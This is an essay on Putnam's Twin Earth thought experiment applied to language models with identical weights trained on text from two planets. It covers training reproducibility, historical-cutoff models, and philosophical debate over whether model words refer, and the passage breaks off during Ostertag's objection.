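# Twin Earth and Language Models: What Identical Models Trained on Text from Different Worlds Would Mean

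## Putnam's Twin Earth, and what a language model learns from text

Twin Earth is a thought experiment in the philosophy of language about what determines a word's meaning. It imagines two people who are exactly alike on the inside but live on planets with different liquids in their rivers, and who both call their liquid "water". The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that they mean different things by the word, so meaning depends partly on the world around the speaker. He published the first version in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) and a much longer one in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can take the place of the two people. A model contains a very long list of numbers, and two models can have identical lists, while a model trained only on text has had no contact with any liquid.

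### The story and its target

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or kind in the world that it picks out. A word's extension is the set of all the things it is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. Meaning involves more than extension. If every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, but they differ in meaning. Philosophers therefore distinguished a second part of meaning, the intension, which is roughly the concept that goes with a term. They also assumed that terms with the same intension must have the same extension, though Putnam remarks that nobody had ever argued for this.

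Putnam reduced the traditional view of meaning to two assumptions: that knowing what a term means is just a matter of being in the right psychological state, and that a term's meaning determines its extension. He used "psychological state" in what he called the narrow sense, for states that do not presuppose the existence of anyone besides the person in them. Pain is such a state, but jealousy in the ordinary sense is not, because being jealous of someone requires that person to exist. Together the two assumptions entail that speakers in the same narrow state refer to the same things, and Twin Earth is a counterexample to this conclusion.

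Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like Earth, where people even speak English. The liquid that fills its lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst has a long, complicated formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, instead of H2O. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell it from water. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same on both planets. After analyzing the liquid, they would report home that on Twin Earth the word "water" means XYZ, and visitors from Twin Earth would likewise report that on Earth it means H2O.

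Putnam then moves the story back to about 1750, before chemists on either planet knew the composition of what they called "water". Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 6*, credits Henry Cavendish with the later discovery on Earth. Oscar1 is a typical English speaker on Earth and Oscar2 is his counterpart on Twin Earth. They have the same beliefs about the stuff each calls "water", and their feelings and interior monologue can match as well. The date matters because a modern pair of Oscars would differ psychologically, since one would have learned "H2O" at school and the other "XYZ". Although the Oscars of 1750 don't differ in this way, Putnam holds that Oscar1's word already applied to H2O and Oscar2's to XYZ, some fifty years before scientists on either planet could have found out.

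The argument in steps:

1. In 1750 Oscar1 and Oscar2 are in the same narrow psychological state.
2. Oscar1's word "water" is true of H2O and not of XYZ. Oscar2's word "water" is true of XYZ and not of H2O.
3. So two speakers can be in the same narrow psychological state and refer to different things.
4. If two words differ in reference, they differ in meaning.
5. So Oscar1 and Oscar2 mean different things by "water".
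6. Nothing inside the two men differs, so something outside them must help to settle what they mean. In Putnam's phrase, "'meanings' just ain't in the head!"

### Where the argument can be resisted

Much of this is stipulation or logic, but the claim that Oscar1's word excluded XYZ in 1750 is an obvious one to dispute. If he had been given a glass of XYZ, he would have called it "water" without hesitation. Why say that he was wrong, rather than that the word had a broader meaning then, which chemistry later narrowed?

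Putnam's answer starts from how people teach such a word. Someone points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water". The speaker assumes that the stuff in the glass is the same liquid as most of what the community has called "water" on other occasions, and takes the lesson back if the glass turns out to hold gin. Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on their nature, which may take any amount of research to establish. So an English speaker of 1750 who applied "water" to XYZ would have mistaken it for the same liquid as the stuff in Lake Michigan. By 1800 or 1850, English speakers would have known that the two liquids were different, but the word's meaning would not have changed.

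There are two ways to take the lesson with the glass, and Putnam writes them out as formulas. Simplified a little, they are:

- For every possible world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the sample in W.
- For every possible world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the sample in the actual world.

If the first formula is right, "water" has a single meaning on both planets, which picks out H2O here and XYZ there. If the second is right, water is H2O everywhere, and the Twin Earth word is a different word with the same spelling. Putnam chooses the second, because a person who points at the glass intends to name the substance in it. He calls such words rigid, a term he borrows from the philosopher Saul Kripke. I find the case for rigidity strong as a description of how people now talk about water, but weaker as proof of what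 Oscar1 meant, since he never had to choose between the two formulas.

The premise that a difference in reference makes a difference in meaning can also be doubted. Putnam himself notes that a defender of the traditional view could reject it and keep meanings in the head, accepting that the same meaning can pick out different liquids in different surroundings. The argument also depends on the water on Earth being a single kind of stuff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, if some of it had turned out to be H2O and some XYZ, the English word "water" would have applied to both, and the two Oscars would have been talking about the same thing.

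Water is also an awkward example, because human bodies contain so much of it that Oscar2 could hardly be an exact copy of Oscar1. Putnam's other examples avoid this problem. Suppose that only an expert can tell aluminum pans from molybdenum ones, and that the two metals' names are switched on Twin Earth. An ordinary speaker on each planet could then be in the same state when saying "aluminum" and still refer to a different metal. Putnam also said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms. He explained this by a division of linguistic labor. For example, most people who wear gold rings cannot test for gold, and they rely on the few who can.

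### Wide and narrow content

Externalism is the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the speaker or thinker. Putnam's argument concerned words, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended it to thoughts. If "water is wet" means different things when the two men say it, then they also express different beliefs, and only Oscar1 believes that water is wet.

The content of a word or thought is what it represents. Wide content depends on the environment, so it can differ between internal duplicates. Internal states alone determine narrow content, so internal duplicates must share it. The dispute is about whether two things that are alike inside can differ in what they mean. Externalists think they can, while some philosophers disagree and reject Putnam's verdict on the Oscars. Many defenders of narrow content take a middle position, that the Oscars' thoughts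 differ in wide content but share a narrow content, though they disagree about what that narrow content is.

According to externalism, a thought can be inside the head even though its content depends partly on things outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* illustrates this with a comparison from Donald Davidson. A red patch of skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sunburn is still on the skin. A doctor who examined only the skin could miss the difference between sunburn and an identical patch with another cause.

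In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of philosophers, 58% of the 1,514 who answered the question on mental content accepted or leaned toward externalism, and 26% internalism. Sarah Sawyer, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, overstated the agreement when she told Edmonds, "We're all externalists now."

### How a text-trained model is made

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and lower probabilities to other words. To write text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Strictly speaking, the model predicts tokens, which in English are mostly whole words and sometimes pieces of words.

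The model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how the network processes a sentence. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, then revises each list layer by layer in light of the others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the numbers for "it" come to reflect "class". The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The network uses the last of them to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

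Training sets the weights. A program feeds the network a passage from the corpus, the body of training text, and compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error, or loss, is

−log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

which is close to zero when the network gave the right token a high probability and large when it gave it a low one. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and its developers trained it on over 15 trillion tokens.

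This first stage, pretraining, produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on sample questions with good answers and on replies that people have ranked. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but as Jurafsky and Martin point out, a user's prompt changes only the context and the activations.

Training never includes the things that the text is about. Suppose the training text contains "after the rain the barrel was full of", followed by "water". The calculation uses a row of code numbers, one for each token. If the writer lived on Twin Earth and the barrel held XYZ instead of H2O, the row would be the same and would change the same weights by the same amounts. Fine-tuning adds more tokens and some scores. Adding camera images would not obviously help distinguish the two liquids, since XYZ looks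 just like water.

A language model can still learn a great deal from text alone. A model that learns to complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" with "flowers" has picked up something about how the four words relate. In the same way, it can learn that "water" goes with rain, thirst and rivers. People disagree about whether this is enough for the model to mean anything by its words. Skeptics compare the model to someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language, where every definition leads only to more words. According to Millière and Buckner, externalists can reply that the training text came from people whose words were already connected to the world.

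### The twin models

The base case replaces Putnam's two men with two language models. Developers on each planet train a model on that planet's text, and the two models end up with exactly the same weights. Given the same prompt, they compute the same activations and assign the same probabilities to every next token. If both write "water is wet", is the Earth model's sentence about H2O and the Twin Earth model's about XYZ? Putnam's argument does not automatically apply to the models, because Oscar1 drank H2O and could point to a glass of it, whereas the Earth model is connected to the liquid only through what people wrote.

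The other cases each change part of this arrangement. The two planets' text might differ so much that no training run could give both models the same weights. A single model might train on text from both planets and so learn the word "water" from writers who were talking about two different liquids. Developers might train a model on Earth text and later fine-tune it on Twin Earth text, much as a traveler might move between the planets without noticing. The same weights might also arise without training, for example from a random number generator, and would then have no connection to either planet's writers. Finally, the liquid might be the same everywhere while two communities use one word differently, as in Burge's example of a patient who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh.

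## Whether text from two planets could produce the same model

The thought experiment stipulates that the twin models have the same weights. For two actual training runs to produce the same weights, the training procedure would have to give the same result whenever it started from the same inputs, and the two planets would have to supply the same text. Engineers can now make training repeatable in this way, with some care, but getting the same text from both planets is much harder because their chemistry differs.

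### Training as a calculation

Training repeats one step a very large number of times. Developers choose a network design, fill its weights with random numbers and cut the corpus into batches, which they put in some order. Write W₀ for the starting weights, B₁, B₂ and so on for the batches, and F for the rule that turns the current weights and the next batch into new weights. Then

Wₜ = F(Wₜ₋₁, Bₜ).

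F covers the network's architecture, the loss, the size of each adjustment and the way the chips do arithmetic, none of which depends on whether the people who wrote the text drank H2O or XYZ. Training programs also keep some running averages from step to step, which count here as part of W. Suppose that developers on Earth and Twin Earth use the same F, the same W₀ and the same batches in the same order. After the first step, both have F(W₀, B₁). They then start the second step with the same weights and the same batch, so their weights also match after that step and every later one.

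Training on both planets could in principle use the same random numbers, because a computer generates them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists everything that jointly fixes a model's weights: the training code, the data, settings such as batch size and seed, the random numbers actually drawn, the software and the hardware. It lists the random numbers separately from the seed because, when many machines share the work, the numbers drawn also depend on how the machines schedule it.

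### Repeating a run bit for bit

In practice, two runs with the same data and the same seed often end with different weights. The main cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, suppose a calculator keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

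Computer chips keep more digits but have the same problem. A GPU, the chip most developers use for training, splits a long sum among many small processors and then combines their partial results. If it combines them in the order they arrive, that order can change from one run to the next. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, write that differences this small are enough for two runs of the same configuration to produce meaningfully different models. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect in some experimental language models, where the loss differed by up to about 0.02 nats between reruns of a single configuration. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and a difference of 0.02 nats changes the typical probability of the correct token by about 2%.

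Developers can remove this variation by fixing the order of the additions. *eTracer* (2026) fixed every seed, used its software's deterministic modes and repeated a run on matching hardware, getting the same losses at every step and the same final weights, bit for bit. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found that fine-tuning with a fixed seed repeated exactly under deterministic settings but not under the default ones. The deterministic settings added no overhead at that scale, but they put the weights on a different path from the default one within the first steps. Developers on the two planets would therefore have to choose the same settings, and also the same machines. According to Yang and colleagues, the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used software library, guarantees a match only within one release on one platform. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) says its framework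 for repeatable experiments guarantees identical results in an identical environment but only statistically similar ones on different hardware.

The same applies to large models. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens, for which the company wrote deterministic versions of the basic operations. The usual code lets processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. DeepSeek instead gave each processor its own running total and then summed these in a fixed order. It did so for practical reasons, since faults are easier to trace in a run that repeats exactly. Confirming that a whole run repeats would mean paying for it twice. Hatta cites a 2025 survey by Semmelrock and colleagues that describes the cost of retraining as a particular obstacle for large language models, but considers full reproducibility "difficult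 but not impossible".

Given the same input, twin models should also have the same activations when they run on matching computers, and approximately the same activations otherwise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bitwise identical results from identical models and inputs when the chip type, software, number format and division of the model among chips stayed fixed. If these change, the same weights can produce different results. Yang and colleagues cite measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy varied by as much as nine percentage points with the batch size and the number and generation of GPUs.

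### Bodies made of water

Human beings cannot meet this standard because their bodies contain water. Oscar1 has H2O in his brain, while Oscar2 has XYZ in his. Someone who thinks meanings are in the head could say that this inner difference, rather than anything outside the two men, is why they mean different things.

The objection barely weakens Putnam's argument, even without his other examples, which avoid it. He claimed only that the two men are in the same psychological state, and it would be odd if the chemistry of the fluid in a man's brain cells, which neither man can detect, determined what he was talking about. But this reply relies on a judgment about which inner differences matter to the mind, and the two sides might disagree about that.

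With language models, no such judgment is necessary. A weight file is a list of numbers, and a program can compare two such files digit by digit. The files can be identical even though the disks that hold them are made of different atoms and might be different kinds of disk. If a critic required the computers to match physically as well, the problem still would not return, because the circuits of a chip contain no water. A data center may use water for cooling, but the cooling system plays no part in the calculation. In this one respect, a language model is a cleaner subject for the thought experiment than a person, whether or not it has a psychology.

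### Text before and after the 1780s

All this assumes that the developers on both planets have the same text. They might if it all dates from before the 1780s, when chemists discovered what water is made of. Until then, people on both planets could have written exactly the same things about rain, wells, thirst and drowning. Every author on Twin Earth would have to choose the same words as a counterpart on Earth, which would be an extraordinary coincidence, but Putnam's story already assumes coincidences of this kind.

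Even so, XYZ would have to resemble water more closely than Putnam required. He stipulated only that the two liquids are indistinguishable at normal temperatures and pressures. By 1750, steam engines, which heat water above normal temperatures, had been pumping out English mines for decades. Chemists also knew that some metals give off an inflammable gas in dilute acid well before they learned that this gas, hydrogen, is a component of water. If XYZ behaved differently in a boiler or a flask of acid, engineers and chemists would have written about it, and the two planets' texts would have differed early.

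The two planets' texts differ after the 1780s in any case. Writers on Earth come to write "H2O" where writers on Twin Earth write "XYZ". A batch that contains one formula changes the model's weights differently from a batch that contains the other, so every later training step starts from different weights. Even a change in rounding is enough to make two runs produce different models, so there is no reason to expect later training to remove the effect of a change in the text.

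### Swapping one formula for the other

Suppose that the two corpora are identical except that "H2O" and "XYZ" are swapped throughout, and, for simplicity, that each formula is a single token. Training would carry this difference into the models as a change of label, without affecting the rest of the model.

Text from two planets would produce the same model, given the right starting weights. A network looks up each token it reads in a table, where the token's row is a list of numbers called its embedding. The network uses a second table, also with one row per token, to score candidates for the next token. Some models use one table for both. All the other weights, the inner ones, apply to the numbers from the first table and never to the tokens themselves.

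Write s for the swap, so that s(H2O) = XYZ, s(XYZ) = H2O, and s(t) = t for every other token t. Write E(t) for the Earth model's embedding of t, U(t) for its row in the scoring table and θ for its inner weights, and use E′, U′ and θ′ for the Twin Earth model. The two models begin with the same inner weights and with the two rows exchanged:

θ′ = θ, E′(s(t)) = E(t), U′(s(t)) = U(t).

For example, if the Earth model's row for "H2O" starts as (0.3, −0.1) and its row for "XYZ" starts as (−0.2, 0.5), then the Twin Earth model's row for "XYZ" starts as (0.3, −0.1) and its row for "H2O" starts as (−0.2, 0.5).

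1. Where the Earth text has the token t, the Twin Earth text has s(t). The Twin Earth model looks up E′(s(t)), which equals E(t), so both models begin with the same lists of numbers.
2. Because their inner weights are equal, they compute the same activations in every layer. Call the last one h.
3. The Earth model's score for t as the next token is h · U(t), the two lists multiplied entry by entry and added up. The Twin Earth model's score for s(t) is h · U′(s(t)), which is the same number. It therefore gives "XYZ" exactly the probability that the Earth model gives "H2O".
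4. If the token that actually comes next on Earth is t, on Twin Earth it is s(t). Both models gave the correct token the same probability, so their losses are equal.
5. The training rule makes the same change to the inner weights of both models, and it changes the Twin Earth rows for s(t) just as it changes the Earth rows for t. The three equations still hold after the step.
6. The next step starts from the same relation, so it holds until training ends.

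The trained models have the same inner weights, and their embedding tables are identical except that the rows for "H2O" and "XYZ" are swapped. The row for "water" is the same in both. The Earth model completes "the chemical formula of water is" with "H2O", and the Twin Earth model completes it with "XYZ" with the same probability.

A start with the two rows exchanged is as likely as the original, because developers usually draw all the rows at random from one distribution. If the Twin Earth developers drew their own numbers, the models would not match exactly, but the range of models they might get would be the same as on Earth, apart from the label.

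Two technicalities can prevent an exact match. To turn scores into probabilities, a model adds up a term for every token in the vocabulary, and the exchanged rows enter that sum in a different order, which can change the rounding. Some models also use a token's identity outside the tables. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, for instance, a token's vocabulary number determines, by a fixed formula, which parts of the network process it, so "H2O" and "XYZ" could go to different parts. Both problems disappear if the Twin Earth developers give "XYZ" the vocabulary number that "H2O" has on Earth, and vice versa. The two corpora are then the same sequence of numbers, and the weight files are identical in every bit, although the lists that turn numbers back into letters still differ.

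### Why a swap of names is not enough

Real corpora from the two planets would differ in more than the formula for water, because hydrogen and oxygen come up throughout chemistry and in many other subjects. People on Earth write that an electric current splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and that burning hydrogen produces water. They use water's composition to explain rust, photosynthesis and the freezing of lakes. The name "hydrogen" comes from Greek words for "water" and "producing", and its German equivalent, *Wasserstoff*, contains the German word for water.

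If the swap changes only the formula, the Twin Earth corpus will contain sentences such as "an electric current splits XYZ into hydrogen and oxygen". If these sentences are true, XYZ consists of hydrogen and oxygen, so it is just water written with a different formula.

So the swap must also replace "hydrogen" and "oxygen" with the names of XYZ's ingredients. Call the first of these X. A consistent swap replaces a token everywhere, and people on Earth write about hydrogen in connection with balloons, sugar, natural gas and the sun as well as water. On Twin Earth, then, X must be the lightest gas, fill balloons, be part of sugar and natural gas, and make up most of the sun. X now looks very much like hydrogen. The same reasoning applies to oxygen, which people breathe and which makes up much of the Earth's crust, and the swap would spread from these two elements to every compound that contains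 them.

Anyone who wants matching modern corpora thus has two options, and both have problems. The first is to let XYZ play exactly the same role as water in every reaction, measurement and explanation that anyone has written about. It is then doubtful that XYZ is a different substance at all. A philosopher could reply that XYZ differs in some way that never affects any experiment, but Putnam's account of "same liquid" relies on a difference that research could establish. In his story, visitors from Earth analyze the liquid and find out that it isn't H2O.

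If XYZ instead has its own chemistry, the corpora differ in structure. No word on Twin Earth occurs in all the places where "hydrogen" occurs on Earth, so no swap of tokens turns one corpus into the other, and the derivation doesn't apply. The inner weights will differ too, because training fits them to the pattern of which words occur together.

Text from the two planets could still produce the same model if the developers keep chemistry out of it. They could train on nursery rhymes, remove every document that mentions what water is made of, or use only text written before anyone knew. Several groups have tried something like the last option for other reasons.

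### Models trained on old text

Historians, social scientists and AI researchers have become interested in models trained only on text up to a chosen date. Researchers can use such a model to test whether AI could have made a discovery before people did, or to study how people once wrote. TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present in *A Language Model from 1913*, has the most detailed record of how it was made. The largest model in the table below is talkie, which was trained on English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) gives the sizes of two others, Ranke-4B and TimeCapsuleLLM. TimeCapsuleLLM began as a student's hobby project, and Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* reports that one release was trained on 90 gigabytes of text.

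| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff | Later material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, from 1700 on | 1913 | Correct details on up to 0.6% of later events |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 | Correct details on up to 0.9% of later events |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 | Not in the test by Luo and colleagues |
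| TimeCapsuleLLM | Up to 1.2 billion | 90 gigabytes, London, 1800 to 1875 | 1875 | No later events, but it writes "Digitized by Google" |

Luo and colleagues got these percentages by asking each model about 1,744 historical events and counting how often it gave correct information that was not in the question. The models scored low on later events partly because they recall little in general. On events from before its cutoff, TimeCapsuleLLM scored only 0.5%, and the best version of TypewriterLM scored about 20%.

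The leaks have ordinary causes. TypewriterLM correctly dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, five years after its cutoff, and Luo and colleagues traced the answer to a series on American mineral resources. The library's records dated the series by its first year, 1882, so later volumes passed the filter. The 13-billion-parameter talkie can give details about the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues say such material typically comes from misdated documents and from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. They also used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge answers when they fine-tuned talkie for conversation, and they acknowledge that this influenced talkie's behavior.

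All four models were trained on text too late to stand in for Putnam's speakers of 1750. Writers could draw on "H2O" and its consequences for most or all of the period each corpus covers. TypewriterLM's corpus begins in 1700, but most of it dates from 1800 to 1900.

The closest candidate is in Chinese. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 books selected as older than 1840. Liu also trained a smaller model, with 294 million parameters, after dropping every book labeled as belonging to the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644. The smaller model's training text came to 773 million tokens, at roughly one per character. European chemistry took decades to reach Chinese readers, so even the 1840 model may have had little or no text on the composition of water. But Liu's cleaned collection still contained later material, including 2,741 notes in a medical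 classic by its 1924 editor.

A small leak of later text into a training corpus does little harm for most purposes, but two models can be exact twins only if there is no leak at all. Kocur, who built a corpus of Polish text from 1800 to 1918, estimated that later writing in one of its sources made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. At the lower rate, a corpus of a billion tokens from before 1780 would contain about 400,000 tokens of later text. Even one chemistry lesson among them would make the Earth model's weights differ from its twin's.

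No real pair of models differs only in what the writers of their training text were talking about, or even only in the date of that text. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same architecture and the same amount of compute, but they used text from today's web, which differs from old books in almost every way. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which used talkie in a psychological study, notes that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff.

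### Twins that are almost identical

The thought experiment may not need the models to be exactly identical. Models that behave almost identically are easy to produce. Liu trained the smaller version of the 1840 model twice and tested both models on chronicles of Chinese history. In every decade, the second model's average loss per character was between 0.99 and 1.03 times the first's.

Liu's experiments also suggest how a limited difference in text affects a model. Liu trained another version on the same text plus 2.7% more: the court records of the five reigns after 1820 and 113 books that Liu had dated to between 1841 and 1911. On events before the 1820s, the original model's loss was 0.99 to 1.02 times the extended model's, about as close as two runs on the same text. The ratio was 1.07 for the 1820s and between 1.10 and 1.20 from the 1840s on. If this carries over to Twin Earth, models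 trained on the two planets' modern text would differ on chemistry but be hard to tell apart on rain or thirst.

How much this matters depends on where the remaining difference comes from. If two developers, one on each planet, train on the same pre-1780 text without deterministic settings, their models will differ slightly because of rounding. Two runs on Earth differ in the same way and by as much, and nobody would conclude that one of them is about a different liquid. Nor could anyone tell from the weights which model came from which planet. So someone who believes that inner states fix meaning can't use this difference to explain why the two models mean different things by "water", if they do, and Putnam's argument is almost unaffected.

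Models trained on modern text would differ internally in a way that bears directly on the word "water", because one would link it to "H2O" and the other to "XYZ". A defender of the traditional view can say that, for each model, the word refers to whatever fits the description the model has learned. Since the descriptions differ, this would explain any difference in reference without appealing to the models' surroundings. Putnam avoided the same problem with the Oscars by moving the story back to 1750. The equivalent for near-identical models is to exclude the composition of water from both corpora and accept any small differences left by rounding.

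## What the twin models' word "water" refers to

Externalists hold that if the twin models' word "water" refers to anything, it refers to H2O when the Earth model writes it and to XYZ when the Twin Earth model does. The models have identical weights and activations, so the difference in reference has to come from the training text, which people on Earth wrote about H2O and people on Twin Earth wrote about XYZ. Some philosophers who agree with Putnam about the two Oscars still deny that a language model's words refer to anything.

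### Thinkers who have only language

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) describes a pair very like the twin models in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* The paper, which he first gave as an address to the American Philosophical Association in January 2023, criticizes the argument that language models cannot think because they have no senses.

Chalmers starts with a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. It could do arithmetic, or think "I think, therefore I am". It probably could not have the ordinary concept of water, which seems to require some connection to water itself. The closest it could come is a description of some stuff in its surroundings that has certain properties.

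He then gives the thinker language. A "pure thinker/talker" takes in text and produces text but has no other contact with the world. If it receives sentences about Obama's presidency and his home state, it can begin to think about Obama, as people can think about someone they know only from newspapers. It can acquire the concept of water in the same way, because the people who wrote the sentences had encountered water, and their sentences connect the thinker/talker to it. It could use some words, such as "red", correctly in conversation without fully understanding the concepts.

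Chalmers imagines two physically identical thinker/talkers, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, and concludes that the first refers to H2O and the second to XYZ. But he stipulates that these beings think and understand, and says he is not asserting this of language models. He doesn't try to show that the models refer, and claims only that if they can, there is "no obvious reason" why what they refer to could not depend on the environment in a similar way.

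### Ants, Luke and Peano

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) ask whether the words a model produces refer to anything. They set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

They imagine a picnic at which ants crawling through the sand happen to leave tracks in the shape of "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing. The question is whether a model's output is more like the tracks or the message.

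In outline, they argue as follows:

1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, and the matching part of the ants' tracks does not.
2. Luke's knowledge can't explain this. He has read one sentence about Peano, and it was false. His only substantial belief about the man is true of Gödel, so if his beliefs determined what he was talking about, he would be talking about Gödel.
3. Luke's word has a history that the tracks lack. He got it from a text whose writer got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself.
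4. Twin Earth supports the same explanation. What set the two planets' speakers apart was not their beliefs or inferences about "water" but which liquid had figured in the word's history.
5. So a word can refer even if its user has never encountered the thing, couldn't recognize it and has no true beliefs about it of any substance. The right word history can be enough.
6. If developers train a model on the text that Luke read, the model's word "Peano" comes from the same source as his.

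Mandelkern and Linzen aim only to defeat one argument against reference in language models, the argument that models receive only strings of symbols and that the arrangement of symbols never determines what they stand for. They reply that the strings' histories connect them to things, whether or not the model has access to those histories. The case for saying that the twin models' word "water" refers to different things depends entirely on this reply, because the models' strings are the same and only the histories differ.

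Mandelkern and Linzen say that whether a training run continues the chain in the right way is a tricky question, and that they have no decisive argument. Their main evidence is that chatbots take part in conversations in what seems an ordinary way, which makes them look more like Luke than like ants. They also describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only outside contact is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to converse through the screen, most people would accept that his word "Peano" referred to Peano. This shows that isolation alone doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is human, and a skeptic can say that people judge his case this way because he obviously has a mind.

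### From names to "water"

Although "Peano" is a name and "water" is a word for a kind of stuff, Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that the difference doesn't matter here. He relies on Kripke's account of reference, in which someone first fixes what a word refers to, by pointing or by giving a description, and other people then pass the word on. For a word for a kind of stuff, such as "gold", the first speakers point to some samples and use the word for whatever substance nearly all the samples consist of. The word then spreads in the same way as a name. A text-trained model can't point at a glass of water, but it doesn't need to, because people on its planet fixed what "water" refers to long ago.

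Koch extends the argument to a wider class of words, which the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms. These words apply to whatever stands in the right relation to certain samples in the actual world. "Water", for instance, applies to whatever is the same liquid as the actual samples, as in the second of Putnam's two formulas. Koch also counts words for social kinds, such as "money", as paradigm terms.

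Koch also tries to settle whether the model needs intentions for its words to refer, a question Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. Kripke thought that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark breaks the chain linking the name to the emperor. Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, and so no intentions. He points out that people mostly use words automatically, and that their words keep the same reference unless they decide to use them differently. On his view, a person's use of a word has to be tied to earlier speakers' use only when the person first learns it. An intention can make that link in people, and Koch holds that training makes it in a language model, because developers build the model to use words as they are used in the training text.

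The twin models give a reason to doubt this. Training matches a model's pattern of usage to the pattern in its corpus, which is the same on both planets. Training therefore preserves usage directly, and preserves reference only because of where the usage came from. Koch could answer that Luke is in the same position, since his intention to use "Peano" as others do would be the same if the others had been talking about someone else.

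Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the main causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Koch adapts this to language models by treating a model's statistics about the surrounding words as the information. If the same idea works for "water", the word refers to different substances for the twins, as it does on Kripke's account, because H2O was the main source of what people wrote about "water" on Earth and XYZ was the main source on Twin Earth.

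### The same sentence with two truth values

If the externalists are right, the twin models can write the same sentence and only one of them will be correct. Take twins trained only on text from before the 1780s, which contains neither "H2O" nor "XYZ". A user on each planet gives the model the same note, which explains that these formulas stand for two different compounds and that "Earth" and "Twin Earth" name two planets. The note doesn't mention water. Koch allows that a model could pick up what a word refers to from a chat message, but only for that chat.

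Both users then ask for sentences about water. The two models assign the same probabilities to every token, so they write the same sentences if the programs that pick the tokens also use the same random numbers. The table lists some sentences they might write.

| Sentence | From the Earth model | From the Twin Earth model |
|---|---|---|
| Water is wet. | True, about H2O | True, about XYZ |
| Water is H2O. | True | False |
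| Water is XYZ. | False | True |
| There is no water on Twin Earth. | True | False |
| There is no water on Earth. | False | True |

In every row but the first, exactly one model is right. More reasoning would not help the other, because two identical models with the same prompt and the same random numbers reason the same way. Both could be right only if the users gave them different information, for example by telling each model which planet its training text came from.

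### Why H2O and not oxygen?

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag replies to Mandelkern and Linzen by arguing against what he calls naive externalism, the idea that a word's history alone makes it refer. He acknowledges that they do not explicitly endorse this idea, but he thinks their case for reference in language models relies on it.

Ostertag starts from a theory of explanation on which "why P?" is always short for "why P rather than Q?". A good answer names something that helped cause P and has no counterpart in the case of Q. In his example, John has paresis, a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis and in nobody else. John had untreated syphilis and José and Maryan did not, which explains why he got paresis and they didn't, even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop it.

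He then asks why "water" on Earth refers to H2O rather than XYZ, and why it refers to H2O rather than oxygen. The word's history explains the first, since H2O figures in that history and XYZ doesn't. It doesn't explain the second, because H2O contains oxygen. Oxygen was there whenever people pointed at water, so any chain that leads back to H2O also leads back to oxygen.

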